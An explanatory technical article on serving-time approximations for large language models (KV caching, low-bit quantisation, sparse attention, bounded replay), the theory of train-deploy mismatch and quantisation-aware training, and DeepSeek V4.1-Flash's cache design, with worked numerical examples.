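# Training language models for the approximations used when they are served, and the mismatch between training and deployment

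## What serving-time approximations are

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the preceding tokens. A developer sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, by training it on a large body of text. The developer or another company then runs the network on servers to answer users' requests, which engineers call serving or inference. Serving takes a lot of memory and computation, so operators often run something slightly different from the trained network. They store its numbers in fewer bits, limit it to part of the earlier text, or rebuild a missing piece of its working memory from a short stretch of recent tokens.

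A serving-time approximation is a change that an operator makes to a model's computation to save memory, time or money, and that does not reproduce the exact result. The reference computation is the exact or higher-precision computation with which the approximation is compared. Some approximations are post-hoc, which means they are added to a finished model without further training. Others are training-aware, which means the developer simulates them during training so that the weights can adapt. A train-deploy mismatch is any difference between a model's computation in training and its computation when served. The effect of a mismatch depends a good deal on which part of the computation the operator has changed, and the parts are easiest to see by following one request through a server.

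### One request through a server

Suppose that a user pastes in a long contract and asks a question about it. The server splits the text into tokens, represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. Most operations in a layer treat every token on its own. Attention is the exception: it moves information from one token to another. From the vector of token i the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to i, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

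aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₜ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of channels (components) in a key. A layer runs several such computations in parallel, each called a head.

*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the serving engine vLLM, divides the work on a request into two phases. In the first, called prefill, the server processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which it can do because it knows them in advance. This suits the hardware well. Prefill produces the probabilities for the first new token, along with a key and a value for every prompt token in every layer. The server keeps those keys and values in memory, in what is called the KV cache. In the second phase, called decode, the server generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it computes only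 that token's query, key and value and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache. No step can start before the previous one has finished, so the processor spends most of decode waiting for data from memory.

The user now asks a second question. The new request begins with the same contract, first question and first answer, so a server that has kept the cache can skip prefill for that part, which is called prefix caching. This works because a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. If a single word on the contract's first page changes, the server has to recompute the keys and values of all later tokens. Programs that call tools in long loops, usually called agents, rely heavily on prefix caching because they resend a growing history at every step.

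### The size of the cache

Kwon and colleagues worked out the cost for OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights: two vectors (key and value) × 5,120 channels × 40 layers × 2 bytes per number, or 800 KB for each token. Newer models usually let several query heads share one key-value head, which shrinks the cache. Take a model with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 channels, with 2 bytes per number. Each token then needs

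2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB,

and a conversation of 131,072 tokens needs 16 GiB. If the model has eight billion weights of 2 bytes each, the weights take up about 15 GiB, so a single long conversation occupies more memory than the model that conducts it. Tom's Hardware's *A primer on key AI LLM concepts* warns people who run models at home of the same thing. An accelerator with 80 GB of memory would hold the weights and three such conversations.

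The cache also slows decoding. At each decode step the server must move the weights from memory to the processor, but one transfer serves the whole batch because every request uses the same weights. Caches differ between users, so the server must read each one separately. With ordinary attention, it reads all 16 GiB of the long conversation's cache for each new token. To serve more people on the same machine, operators have to make the cache smaller or read less of it. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, an introduction to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts the model's cache at roughly 2 per cent of what attention with 8 key-value heads and 2-byte numbers would need.

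Some of the saving comes from layers that never keep a full cache. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. With a window of 128 tokens in all 32 layers, the example model's cache would stop growing at 16 MiB. Information can still travel further than 128 tokens, because each token in the window already carries information from its own window in the layer below.

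A linear-attention layer goes further and keeps no entries for individual tokens. It maintains a recurrent state, a summary of fixed size, which it updates at each token. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, write the update as

Sₜ = Aₜ(Sₜ₋₁) + Bₜ,

where Aₜ fades or partly erases the old state and Bₜ is what the new token adds. The state does not grow with the text, but the server overwrites it in place and cannot wind it back to an earlier point. That is awkward for prefix caching, since a user may edit a message in the middle of a conversation, or an agent may branch off from an earlier step. The server can save copies of the state along the way, but they are large. In Qwen3.5-4B, a model that mixes ordinary and linear attention, one copy takes about 49 MiB, against 32 KiB for one token's entry in the KV cache.

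Neither kind of layer is an approximation in itself. If a developer designed and trained a model with sliding windows, the windows are part of the reference computation, and only the server's departures from that computation are approximations.

### Storing numbers in fewer bits

Quantisation replaces each number with the nearest member of a small set. A common 4-bit floating-point format, E2M1, has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, and can represent the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Unscaled values rarely fit that range, so each block of neighbouring numbers shares a scale. The server divides each number by the scale, rounds the result, stores it as a 4-bit code, and multiplies by the scale when it reads the code back.

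The largest magnitude in the block (0.9, −2.3, 0.2, 5.1) is 5.1, and the largest the format can hold is 6, so the scale is 5.1 / 6 = 0.85.

| Original | Divided by 0.85 | Nearest 4-bit value | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| −2.3 | −2.71 | −3 | −2.55 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 5.1 | 6 | 6 | 5.1 | 0 |

The largest number, 5.1, is recovered exactly, but 0.2 is rounded to zero. Without the 5.1, the scale would be 2.3 / 6, about 0.38, and 0.2 would be recovered as 0.19. One large value thus makes the rounding coarser for every number that shares its scale, which is why formats keep the blocks short. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a cache with one 8-bit scale for every 16 channels, which works out at 4.5 bits per number and would reduce the 16 GiB of the example to 4.5 GiB. The scale must also be rounded. The nearest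 8-bit value to 0.85 in that format is 0.875, and with that scale even the 5.1 is recovered slightly wrong, as 5.25.

The effect of this rounding on attention depends on the query. Suppose the block is a key with four channels. A query of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives a score of 3.9 with the original key and 3.4 with the rounded one. After the division by √4 and the exponential, the token's weight relative to the others falls by about 22 per cent. A query of (1, −1, 1, 1) gives 8.5 with both keys because the errors cancel. Real keys have many more channels and the cancellation is usually partial, but the example shows why the average size of the rounding errors doesn't reliably predict their effect on an answer.

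### Reading only part of the cache

Sparse attention leaves the stored numbers alone and skips most of them. A small, cheap component, the indexer, scores the earlier tokens for each new query, and the attention formula then runs over the highest-scoring entries only. As the vLLM project explains for DeepSeek V4, compressing the cache fourfold along the text still leaves 250,000 entries in a sequence of a million tokens, which is why the model selects among them and adds a short sliding window so as not to lose the immediate context. In the successor model, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026), a query in most layers reads a window of 128 positions and at most 512 selected ones. (SGLang is a serving engine like vLLM, and Miles is a training system that uses it.)

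The error has a simple form. Let ε be the share of the full attention weight that falls on the skipped tokens, o_kept the average over the tokens that the layer reads, and o_skipped the average over the rest. The full output is (1 − ε) o_kept + ε o_skipped, and so sparse attention misses it by

ε (o_skipped − o_kept).

If a query puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens and the indexer finds them, ε is close to zero and skipping the other tokens has almost no effect on the result. If a query spreads its weight evenly over 131,072 tokens, any 512 of them carry only 0.4 per cent of it, so the result is good only if the tokens that the layer reads happen to resemble the rest. The indexer can also miss a single token that matters. A bad selection can therefore remove the one sentence of the contract that answers the question, whereas rounding makes every entry slightly less precise.

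Selection by itself saves reading time and not storage, because a later token may need an entry that the current one skips.

### Rebuilding lost state from recent tokens

Servers throw state away when memory runs short. *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), a survey of the field, describes how engines discard an idle session's cache and recompute all of it when the user returns. The user waits longer but gets the same answer the reference computation would have given.

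An exact rebuild of the sliding-window layers needs only as many tokens as the stack of windows can reach back, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives as the number of layers times the window length. In the example model, that is 32 × 128 = 4,096 tokens. Bounded replay instead reruns a fixed number of tokens, which in DeepSeek's case is one window. It reruns the last 128 tokens as though nothing had come before them in the sliding-window part of the model. In a model with only sliding windows, the lowest layer's keys and values would still be exact, because each depends only on its own token. In the next layer, only the last token's would be exact, because every other replayed token has lost part of its window. Above that, none would be exact. LMSYS, whose engine leaves bounded replay off by default, describes it as "an approximation whose quality must be evaluated empirically."

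Unlike rounding, the approximation also depends on what is in the cache at the time. The server replays from wherever the cached beginning of the text ends, so the same conversation can produce slightly different internal states.

Liu, Jin and colleagues apply the idea to recurrent state. To recover the exact state at some position, a server would have to feed in every earlier input again. Their system instead starts from an empty state and feeds in a limited selection of recent inputs. This works if Aₜ has faded the older inputs enough that they no longer matter, which depends on the model. If a layer keeps 90 per cent of its state at each token, about one part in 700,000 remains of what it wrote 128 tokens ago. If it keeps 99 per cent, 28 per cent remains, and if it keeps 99.9 per cent, 88 per cent remains. Dropping the older inputs therefore has almost no effect on a layer that keeps 90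 per cent, but does serious damage at 99.9 per cent unless what the layer remembers has no bearing on the answer.

### Exact optimisations

Many techniques that make serving more efficient do not change the model's output. Ordinary KV caching is exact because the server reads back the same keys and values that it would otherwise recompute. Prefix caching is also exact when the prompts' beginnings match and the stored state is complete. Kwon and colleagues split the cache into small blocks scattered across memory, as an operating system does with pages, and handled two to four times as many requests as earlier systems "without affecting the model accuracy at all". An operator may use the term "cache recovery" both for replaying 4,096 tokens to restore a sliding-window cache, which is exact, and for replaying only 128, which is not.

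"Exact" here means mathematically identical. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order may depend on how many other requests share the batch. LMSYS fixes the order in one part of its engine for this reason. These differences are usually far smaller than those in the table above, but even two servers with no approximations switched on may produce slightly different results.

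### Training with the approximation switched on

The distinction between post-hoc and training-aware use comes from work on quantisation, where both have standard names. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts post-training quantisation, which rounds a finished model, with quantisation-aware training (QAT), which includes the rounding in training. In QAT, the trainer keeps a full-precision copy of the weights. On each forward pass, it rounds them to the low-bit grid, restores them as in the table, and computes the model's error from the restored values, so the network learns from predictions that already include the effects of rounding.

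Rounding has no useful slope. In the example, 0.2 and 0.21 both round to 0, so a small change to the weight has no effect on the rounded value, and the usual method of adjusting weights has no direction to follow. The common remedy is the straight-through estimator, which on the backward pass treats rounding as if it did nothing and applies the resulting adjustment to the full-precision copy. Small adjustments accumulate there. Once the value passes 0.2125, halfway to the next grid point, it rounds to 0.425 instead of 0 and the forward pass changes. Song and colleagues call the estimator a coarse approximation, and weights near such a threshold can flip back and forth without settling.

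Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) developed this procedure at Google for image recognition on phones and described it in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. They had found that rounding a finished network to 8 bits worked well enough for large networks but made small ones much less accurate, partly because a few outlying weights made all the others less precise. With simulated rounding during training, the 8-bit version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 74.9 per cent accuracy, against 76.4 per cent in floating point.

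They also worked to make the phone's arithmetic match the simulation. One processor instruction rounded halves upwards, so that −12 / 8 came out as −1 where correct rounding gives −2. These small errors were always in the same direction, so they caused a significant loss of accuracy, and they had to be corrected in the serving code. A model trained with simulated approximations can therefore still suffer from a mismatch if the simulation and the server differ in a detail.

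Song and colleagues trace low-bit training of language models to work from 2020 and 2021 on networks whose weights take only two or three values. Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2023) claim in *LLM-QAT* to be the first to apply it to large language models, and they rounded the KV cache as well as the weights. Because they lacked the original training data, they had LLaMA-7B, the smallest of the three models they tested, generate text, then trained a rounded copy of each model to match the unrounded model's next-token probabilities on that text. With 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations (the intermediate values inside the network) and a 4-bit cache, LLaMA-7B averaged 60.7 on a set of common-sense tests after this training, compared with 43.2 under the better of two post-hoc methods and 66.2 without rounding. Guessing would score about 35. The 30-billion-weight model was no more robust at this precision,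 falling from 71.4 to 42.5 under the better post-hoc method and reaching 69.9 with training. At 8 bits throughout, LLaMA-7B scored 66.3 with post-hoc rounding and 66.0 with training, so there was no loss for training to recover. The post-hoc models received no extra training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of training with rounding from that of additional training in general, though a gap of 17 points is hard to attribute to additional training alone.

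Developers have since extended the practice beyond rounding. For example, part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training used a form of bounded replay. Developers have also adopted the practice in reinforcement learning, where one engine generates answers and another computes weight updates from them. The training code that LMSYS describes reproduces the rounding of the engine that generates the answers. By contrast, Liu, Jin and colleagues' method for recurrent state is applied after training and doesn't change the model's weights.

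## What theory predicts when training and serving computations differ

Training with an approximation switched on can recover only part of what the approximation costs. To see which part, let L(w) be the loss (the average prediction error) of a model with weights w under the reference computation, and L̃(w) the loss of the same weights under the serving-time approximation. Let w* be the weights that minimise L, and w̃ the weights that minimise L̃. If a developer trains exactly and an operator then serves the result with the approximation, the loss when served is

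L̃(w*) = L(w*) + [L̃(w̃) − L(w*)] + [L̃(w*) − L̃(w̃)].

The bracket L̃(w̃) − L(w*) is the difference in loss between the best training-aware model and the best exact model. It is due to the approximation itself, and training cannot reduce it. The bracket L̃(w*) − L̃(w̃) is the extra loss caused by the mismatch. It cannot be negative, because w̃ minimizes L̃ by definition, and training-aware methods can remove only this part.

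With rounded weights, the unavoidable increase in loss cannot be negative either, because exact training could also have reached the rounded values. With sparse attention it could in principle be negative, because a model that attends to fewer tokens computes a different function, which might predict better.

### Two weights and a rounding server

Suppose that a model has two weights and the loss

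L = (w₁ + w₂ − 0.9)²,

and that the server rounds each weight to the nearest integer. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so training from (0, 0) moves them in step until they reach (0.45, 0.45), where the loss is zero. The server rounds both to 0, and the loss becomes 0.81. No two integers add up to 0.9. The nearest they can come is a sum of 1, for example with (1, 0), which loses 0.01. Of the 0.81, then, 0.01 is the unavoidable cost and 0.80 is the cost of the mismatch.

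The exact loss does not reflect this, because it is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 0.9, and training stops at whichever point on the line it reaches. If training had started from (0.6, 0), it would have stopped at (0.75, 0.15), which rounds to (1, 0), where the loss is only 0.01.

The operator could also keep the weights (0.45, 0.45) and round w₁ up, although 0 is nearer, which would remove all the harm from the mismatch without any training. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, found the same effect in ResNet-18, an image classifier, when they rounded only its first layer to 4 bits. Rounding to the nearest value gave an accuracy of 52.29 per cent. Of 100 random combinations of rounding up and down, 48 did better than that, and the best reached 63.06 per cent. Comparing a model trained for rounding with a carelessly rounded one therefore exaggerates what the training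 achieved.

The idea of fitting a model with the same approximation it will use for prediction is older than language models. Wainwright (2006), in *Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields*, studied statistical models of many interdependent variables, for which exact predictions usually take too much computation. He proved that when predictions have to use an approximation, fitting the parameters with the same approximation can work better than estimating the true parameters, even with unlimited data, because the fitting errors partly cancel the prediction errors.

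That cancellation depends on keeping the same inference method. *Query Training* (2020), which works on similar models, warns that parameters fitted to a crude inference method would probably give catastrophic results under a more accurate one. Likewise, if a language model is trained with an approximation, switching it off at deployment creates a mismatch, and the more precise computation is not necessarily better.

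### Curvature and flat minima

With billions of weights nobody can try every rounding, so theorists approximate the loss near the trained weights. If the server changes the weights by a small amount δ, then

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. At the end of training g is close to zero, so the damage comes almost entirely from the curvature term. Suppose also that the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over half a grid step s in either direction. Each then has an average square of s²/12, and the expected increase in loss is

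(s²/24) × (the sum of the diagonal entries of H).

Removing one bit doubles s, which quadruples the increase in loss. At a flat minimum, where the entries of H are small, the same rounding raises the loss less. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) illustrates this with a one-dimensional loss that has a sharp minimum at 5.0 and a flat one at 13.0. The sharp minimum has the lower loss without rounding, but rounding adds an error of about 14.4 there, which is more than the difference in loss between the two minima.

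The direction of δ matters as well as its size. In the two-weight example, the curvature term equals (δ₁ + δ₂)². Rounding to (0, 0) moves the weights by (−0.45, −0.45), a distance of 0.64, and makes this term 0.81. Rounding to (1, 0) moves them further, by 0.71, but the two changes nearly cancel and the term is only 0.01. Because the loss is flat in one direction and steep in the other, a single measure of flatness can mislead.

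Experiments give the flat-minimum account moderate support. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that learning rates and weight averaging that made language models more robust to rounding also led to flatter minima, though it says only that flatness "might" be the reason. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) tests this more directly, using training methods that seek flat regions. For Pythia-70M, a small language model trained with the common optimiser AdamW, these methods slightly reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding, from an 11.12 per cent increase in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) to about 10.4 per cent.

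Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, argues that a flat minimum does not guarantee robustness to rounding. He rounded 154 checkpoints from the training of Pythia-160m. Between step 77,000 and the end of training at step 143,000, the perplexity of the unrounded model rose only slightly, from 33.4 to 35.3. Over the same period, the increase in perplexity from 4-bit rounding grew from 12.7 to 517 per cent, while the increase from 8-bit rounding stayed below 1 per cent. Armstrong attributes the failure at 4 bits to the coarseness of the grid.

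His figures fit the expansion better than they first appear to. Converted from perplexity to loss, the final damage is 1.82 at 4 bits and 0.0079 at 8 bits, a ratio of about 230. Over the same range, the steps of a 4-bit grid are about 17 times as wide as those of an 8-bit grid, so if damage grows with the square of the step width, as the expansion predicts, the ratio should be about 289. The 8-bit damage also grew about sevenfold after step 77,000, as one would expect if the curvature along the rounding errors had increased. The agreement may be partly luck, because the weights were grouped differently for the two grids and the figures come from one small model. Either way, the exact loss was a poor predictor of how much rounding would damage the model.

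The expansion does fail when the rounding error is large compared with the flat region. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, describe the loss as a valley with a flat floor and steep walls. In a direction y across the valley, their simplest version of the loss is

(μ/2) × max(|y| − r, 0)²,

where r is half the width of the floor and μ the steepness of the walls. On the floor the curvature is zero, so the expansion predicts that any change in y is free. A coarse grid can nevertheless put the rounded weights beyond r, on the wall. More exact training doesn't help, because the exact weights are already on the floor and have no reason to move across it. Training with simulated rounding computes the slope at the rounded weights. If those lie on the wall, the slope is steep and the next update pushes them back. Li and colleagues prove that the rounded weights return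 to the floor within a bounded number of steps, provided that the floor is wide enough for the grid and some further conditions hold.

They also ran a control that the LLM-QAT comparison lacked, giving image classifiers the same amount of extra training without rounding and then rounding them afterwards. This did not close the gap to quantisation-aware training at low precision. In a language model with 213 million weights and the 4-bit E2M1 format, quantisation-aware training moved the weights much less than GPTQ, a post-hoc method based on the second-order expansion, and the two methods moved them in almost perpendicular directions (92 degrees apart). That experiment used a single random seed, and the plots of the loss show only a few slices of a space with millions of dimensions.

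### What each approximation needs from training

The decomposition assumes that a developer can find w̃. How hard this is depends on whether the approximation leaves a usable gradient.

Truncated state is the easy case because the trainer can drop the same tokens the server would drop and compute everything else as usual. A dropped token has no influence on the served answer, so its zero gradient is correct. *Learning Graphical Model Parameters with Approximate Marginal Inference* (2013) did much the same for older statistical models, by stopping an iterative calculation after a fixed number of rounds and training through the truncated version. Bounded replay fits this pattern, even though its error differs from layer to layer.

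Rounding leaves no usable gradient, so trainers rely on the straight-through estimator. With Q for the rounding, w for the full-precision copy of the weights and η for the learning rate, its update is

w ← w − η ∇L(Q(w)).

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, analysed the estimator for neurons that randomly output 0 or 1. They called it biased, meaning its average differs from the true gradient, and noted that even its sign is guaranteed to be correct only for a single layer. They also derived an unbiased alternative, (h − p) × L, where h is the neuron's output and p is its probability of being 1.

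It is less clear what "biased" means for ordinary rounding, which involves no randomness. Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, point out that the model does not use the full-precision copy to make predictions, so the copy's "true" gradient is of little interest. One can instead define bias by comparing the estimator with the slope of the loss averaged over small random shifts of the weight. *End-to-End On-Device Quantization-Aware Training for LLMs at Inference Cost* (2025) proves that, by this standard, the bias can be nearly as large as the gradient when a weight is far from a rounding threshold. In the two-weight example with both weights at 0.2, the averaged slope is practically zero and the estimator returns −1.8. Without that error, though, the weights would never reach the threshold at 0.5. According to *StableQAT* (2026),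 the discrepancy does the most harm at very low precision.

The example also shows that the estimator may miss the best solution. From (0, 0), both weights rise, cross 0.5 at the same moment and round to (1, 1), where the loss is 1.21. The slope then changes sign and both weights fall back, so training alternates between losses of 0.81 and 1.21 and never reaches (1, 0). A slightly uneven start lets training reach it. From (0.05, 0) with a learning rate of 0.01, w₁ crosses the threshold alone and the rounded weights become (1, 0). The slope there is 0.2, so w₁ falls by 0.002 per step until it rounds to 0 again. The slope is then −1.8, and a single step lifts w₁ back over the threshold. The cycle repeats every ten steps, with nine at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.01, and one at (0, 0), where it is 0.81.

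Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues derived the frequency of this oscillation for a single weight as d/s, where d is the distance from the ideal value to the nearest grid point and s is the grid step. For the sum w₁ + w₂, the ideal is 0.9 and the nearest grid point is 1, so the frequency is 0.1, or one training step in ten. A lower learning rate makes the swings smaller but no less frequent, so the loss of the finished model depends partly on the step at which training stops. In the image classifier MobileNetV2 with 3-bit weights, they found many weights right at the rounding thresholds at the end of training. Choosing the rounding of these weights deliberately raised accuracy from 69.50 to 70.12 per cent, and freezing oscillating weights during training raised it to 70.33.

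Language models show the same behaviour. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) found weights gathering near the thresholds in a 150-million-parameter model trained in a 4-bit format, and *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) treats oscillation as a central obstacle to 4-bit training. General guarantees are still scarce. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) describes the theoretical understanding of the estimator as limited, and its own results cover only two-layer networks.

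Sparse attention has a different problem because the tokens it skips get no gradient. If the indexer scores two tokens at 3.0 and 2.9 and the layer reads only the higher one, raising the 2.9 to 2.95 does not change the output. The indexer gets no gradient either if the layer uses its scores only for ranking. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the usual remedy, an auxiliary loss that updates only the indexer. The loss is the KL divergence between the indexer's scores and the main attention's weights, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. For the first few iterations the model runs full attention, so the indexer learns from every token. After this warm-up, the trainer computes the loss over the selected tokens only. A token the indexer wrongly skips then produces no direct correction, so the indexer depends heavily on what it learned during the warm-up.

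Developers can avoid the auxiliary loss. In *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention* (2026), the selector has no training signal, and the rest of the layer learns to produce vectors that are useful when selected. *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) instead draws the selected set at random from a learned distribution. This gives an unbiased gradient with one term that rewards good selections and another that adjusts the weights within the selection.

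### How small errors build up

So far the approximation has acted once. A language model applies it in every layer and for every token. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, describe the build-up over layers by

Rₗ₊₁ ≈ Gₗ Rₗ + Qₗ,

where Rₗ is the squared error entering layer l relative to the squared signal, Qₗ is the error that the layer adds, and Gₗ is the factor by which it amplifies or damps the error it receives. Take 32 layers that each add 0.001. If G is 1, the final error is 0.032. If G is 1.1, it is 0.20, and if G is 0.9, it is just under 0.01. A modest change in the amplification thus matters more than a doubling of the rounding error in every layer.

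Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, rounded to 3 bits after training. Inherited error soon grew larger than new error. The smaller models amplified the inherited error over many consecutive middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or reduced it slightly. After subtracting the score of random guessing, the smallest model kept 31 per cent of its performance on a set of tests and the largest kept 88 per cent.

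Errors also travel along the text. As *KVarN* (2026) explains for a rounded KV cache, an error in one layer's attention alters the keys and values that the next layer stores, and later tokens then read them. In a recurrent state, old errors fade along with old content. If a layer keeps a share a of its state at each token and the server rounds the state every P tokens, independent errors accumulate to at most

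1 / (1 − a²ᴾ)

times the squared error of a single rounding, by the reasoning in *PACE* (2026). With rounding at every token, the factor is about 5 for a layer that keeps 90 per cent, 50 for one that keeps 99 per cent and 500 for one that keeps 99.9 per cent. Rounding only every eighth token reduces the 50 to about 7. The layers with the longest memory are therefore the most sensitive to rounding, just as they are to truncation.

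The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but they may not be. *Low-Bit Recurrent States in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) notes that rounding at every token can erase any update smaller than half a grid step. If the state is 1.0, the step is 0.1 and each token adds 0.04, the server rounds the result back to 1.0 every time, so the state is still 1.0 after a hundred updates.

*Mix-Quant* (2026) contrasts errors during decode, which can change the text itself, with errors during prefill, which distort the cache but leave the user's words unchanged. Once the approximate model picks a different token, it continues from a different text. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of differing, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of matching the reference, and a 10,000-token answer almost never matches. Many of the changed answers will be just as good, since a different word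 often makes no difference.

KL divergence measures the drift without depending on which token is chosen. For next-token distributions p and q, it is Σ p log(p/q), and the divergence between whole answers is the sum of the average divergences at each step. A divergence of 0.001 per token, which would be hard to notice in a short test, becomes 10 over 10,000 tokens. The same accumulation affects reinforcement learning when it corrects for such differences by importance weighting.

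### Sizes, and behaviour outside the loss

Researchers have to measure the constants in these formulas or fit scaling laws to experiments, because the curvature, the width of the valley floor and the amplification in each layer differ between models. The differences are large. Zhou and colleagues cite results in which the same 3-bit method lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 73.7 to 59.2, but that of the 70-billion-weight version only from 79.0 to 77.0. Their own measurements cover weights rounded after training, and they caution against applying the figures to quantisation-aware training. The split into two penalties is also an idealisation, because no developer finds w* or w̃. In practice, developers compare two imperfectly trained models, and the difference between them includes the effect of incomplete optimisation.

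The loss is also an average, so it can hide large changes in particular abilities. The smallest Qwen3 model at 3 bits kept 55 per cent of its performance on common-sense questions but only 16 per cent on questions of knowledge. A large change in a rare behaviour can barely affect the average. If a behaviour involves one token in 100,000 and the loss on those tokens rises by 5, which is enough to make a likely response very unlikely, the average loss rises by 0.00005.

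Training under the approximation does not close this gap, because it minimises the same average. In the two-weight example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of 0.01, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. If the model's response to some rare request depends on w₁ alone, that response would differ between the two solutions, and a developer could find out which one the model gives only by testing it on that request.

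## What DeepSeek reports about training V4.1-Flash for its serving system

Theory doesn't give the size of each penalty, so it has to be measured, and developers rarely publish how they adapted a production model to its server. The fullest published account is *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which DeepSeek released with the model's weights in September 2026. DeepSeek serves this model with a 4-bit cache, a restricted search for relevant tokens and two forms of bounded replay, and it reports training the model for all of these except one form of replay. The report is a developer's account of its own product, so it is a good source on what DeepSeek did and why, but a weaker one on how well the approximations work.

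### Forty layers and two caches

V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. In every layer, a token attends to a window of the 128 most recent tokens, including itself. In all but the lowest two layers, it also attends to up to 512 entries from a global cache, which covers the whole text. The server therefore keeps both a window cache, which stops growing at 128 entries per layer, and the global cache, which grows with the text.

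DeepSeek kept the global cache small by having layers share it. Only four of the 40 layers write to it, and the others read what those four have stored. Three of the four are in the lower half of the model, and they merge each pair of tokens into one entry. The fourth is the lowest layer of the upper half and stores one entry per token. An entry has 512 channels at 4.5 bits each, which makes 288 bytes. With each entry the server stores a 128-channel key for the indexer, which takes another 68 bytes. The total is

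3 × (288 + 68) / 2 + (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token,

which is the figure DeepSeek gives. The 32-layer example model used earlier needs 128 KiB per token, about 147 times as much. In V4.1-Flash, the global cache for a million tokens takes up less than 1 GB.

DeepSeek calls the lower 20 layers the encoder and the upper 20 the decoder. The decoder's global entries come from the encoder's final output and not from the decoder's own layers, so the server can fill the whole global cache by running only the encoder over a prompt. This nearly halves the work of prefill. Of the model's 552 billion main weights, the server uses about 8 billion for each prompt token and 16 billion for each generated token. (The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer picks a few small subnetworks for each token and leaves the rest idle.)

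The window cache is an obstacle to this saving because each decoder layer computes its window keys and values from the output of the layer below. The server therefore cannot start generating until the decoder has processed at least the end of the prompt.

### The cost of exact recovery

In the previous model, DeepSeek-V4, saved window state took up nearly half of the long-term cache that the company keeps on disk. The server saved this state at the end of the prompt and the end of the answer in each turn, and typically kept it for more than 72 hours. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that this storage was mostly wasted, because the window state at a given position is useful only for a few minutes, until the session ends or the next turn begins. The global cache for a long text stays useful longer because users come back to the same text over hours or days.

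By a rough calculation, the encoder's window state at one position in V4.1-Flash would take about 1.3 MB (20 layers × 128 tokens × 512 channels, at one byte each), as much space as the global cache for some 1,470 tokens. In a chat with short turns, a server that saved the window state at every turn would therefore use more space for those states than for the conversation's global cache.

With V4, DeepSeek had proposed saving no window state and recomputing it exactly when needed. The recomputation had to pass through all the layers, and DeepSeek writes that this "proved prohibitive in production deployments". For V4.1-Flash's encoder, an exact rebuild means rerunning 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens (the strict minimum is 2,541, because each token's window includes the token itself).

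With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek moved the window state to a pool of 10 per cent of each machine's main memory, where it expires within minutes. The global cache stays on disk for at least 72 hours. If the user with the long contract asks a second question straight away, the server normally finds both. After lunch, it finds only the global cache and has to rebuild the encoder's window state by bounded replay. DeepSeek describes such misses as infrequent.

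### Encoder replay

To rebuild the state, the server reruns the last 128 tokens of the cached text together with the new ones. If the replay starts at position s and W is the window length, a token at position i attends to the window keys in the range

[max(s, i − W + 1), i].

Suppose the cache covers tokens 1 to 10,000, so s is 9,873. Token 9,900 would normally read the keys of tokens 9,773 to 9,900. In the replay it reads only the 28 keys from token 9,873 onwards. Token 10,000 reads its full window of 128 keys. Over the 128 replayed tokens, each layer performs 8,256 of the usual 16,384 reads, or about half.

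The first layer's keys and values are exact, the second layer's are exact only for the last replayed token, and none are exact from the third layer up. The error starts in the first layer's outputs, because every replayed token except the last has averaged over an incomplete window.

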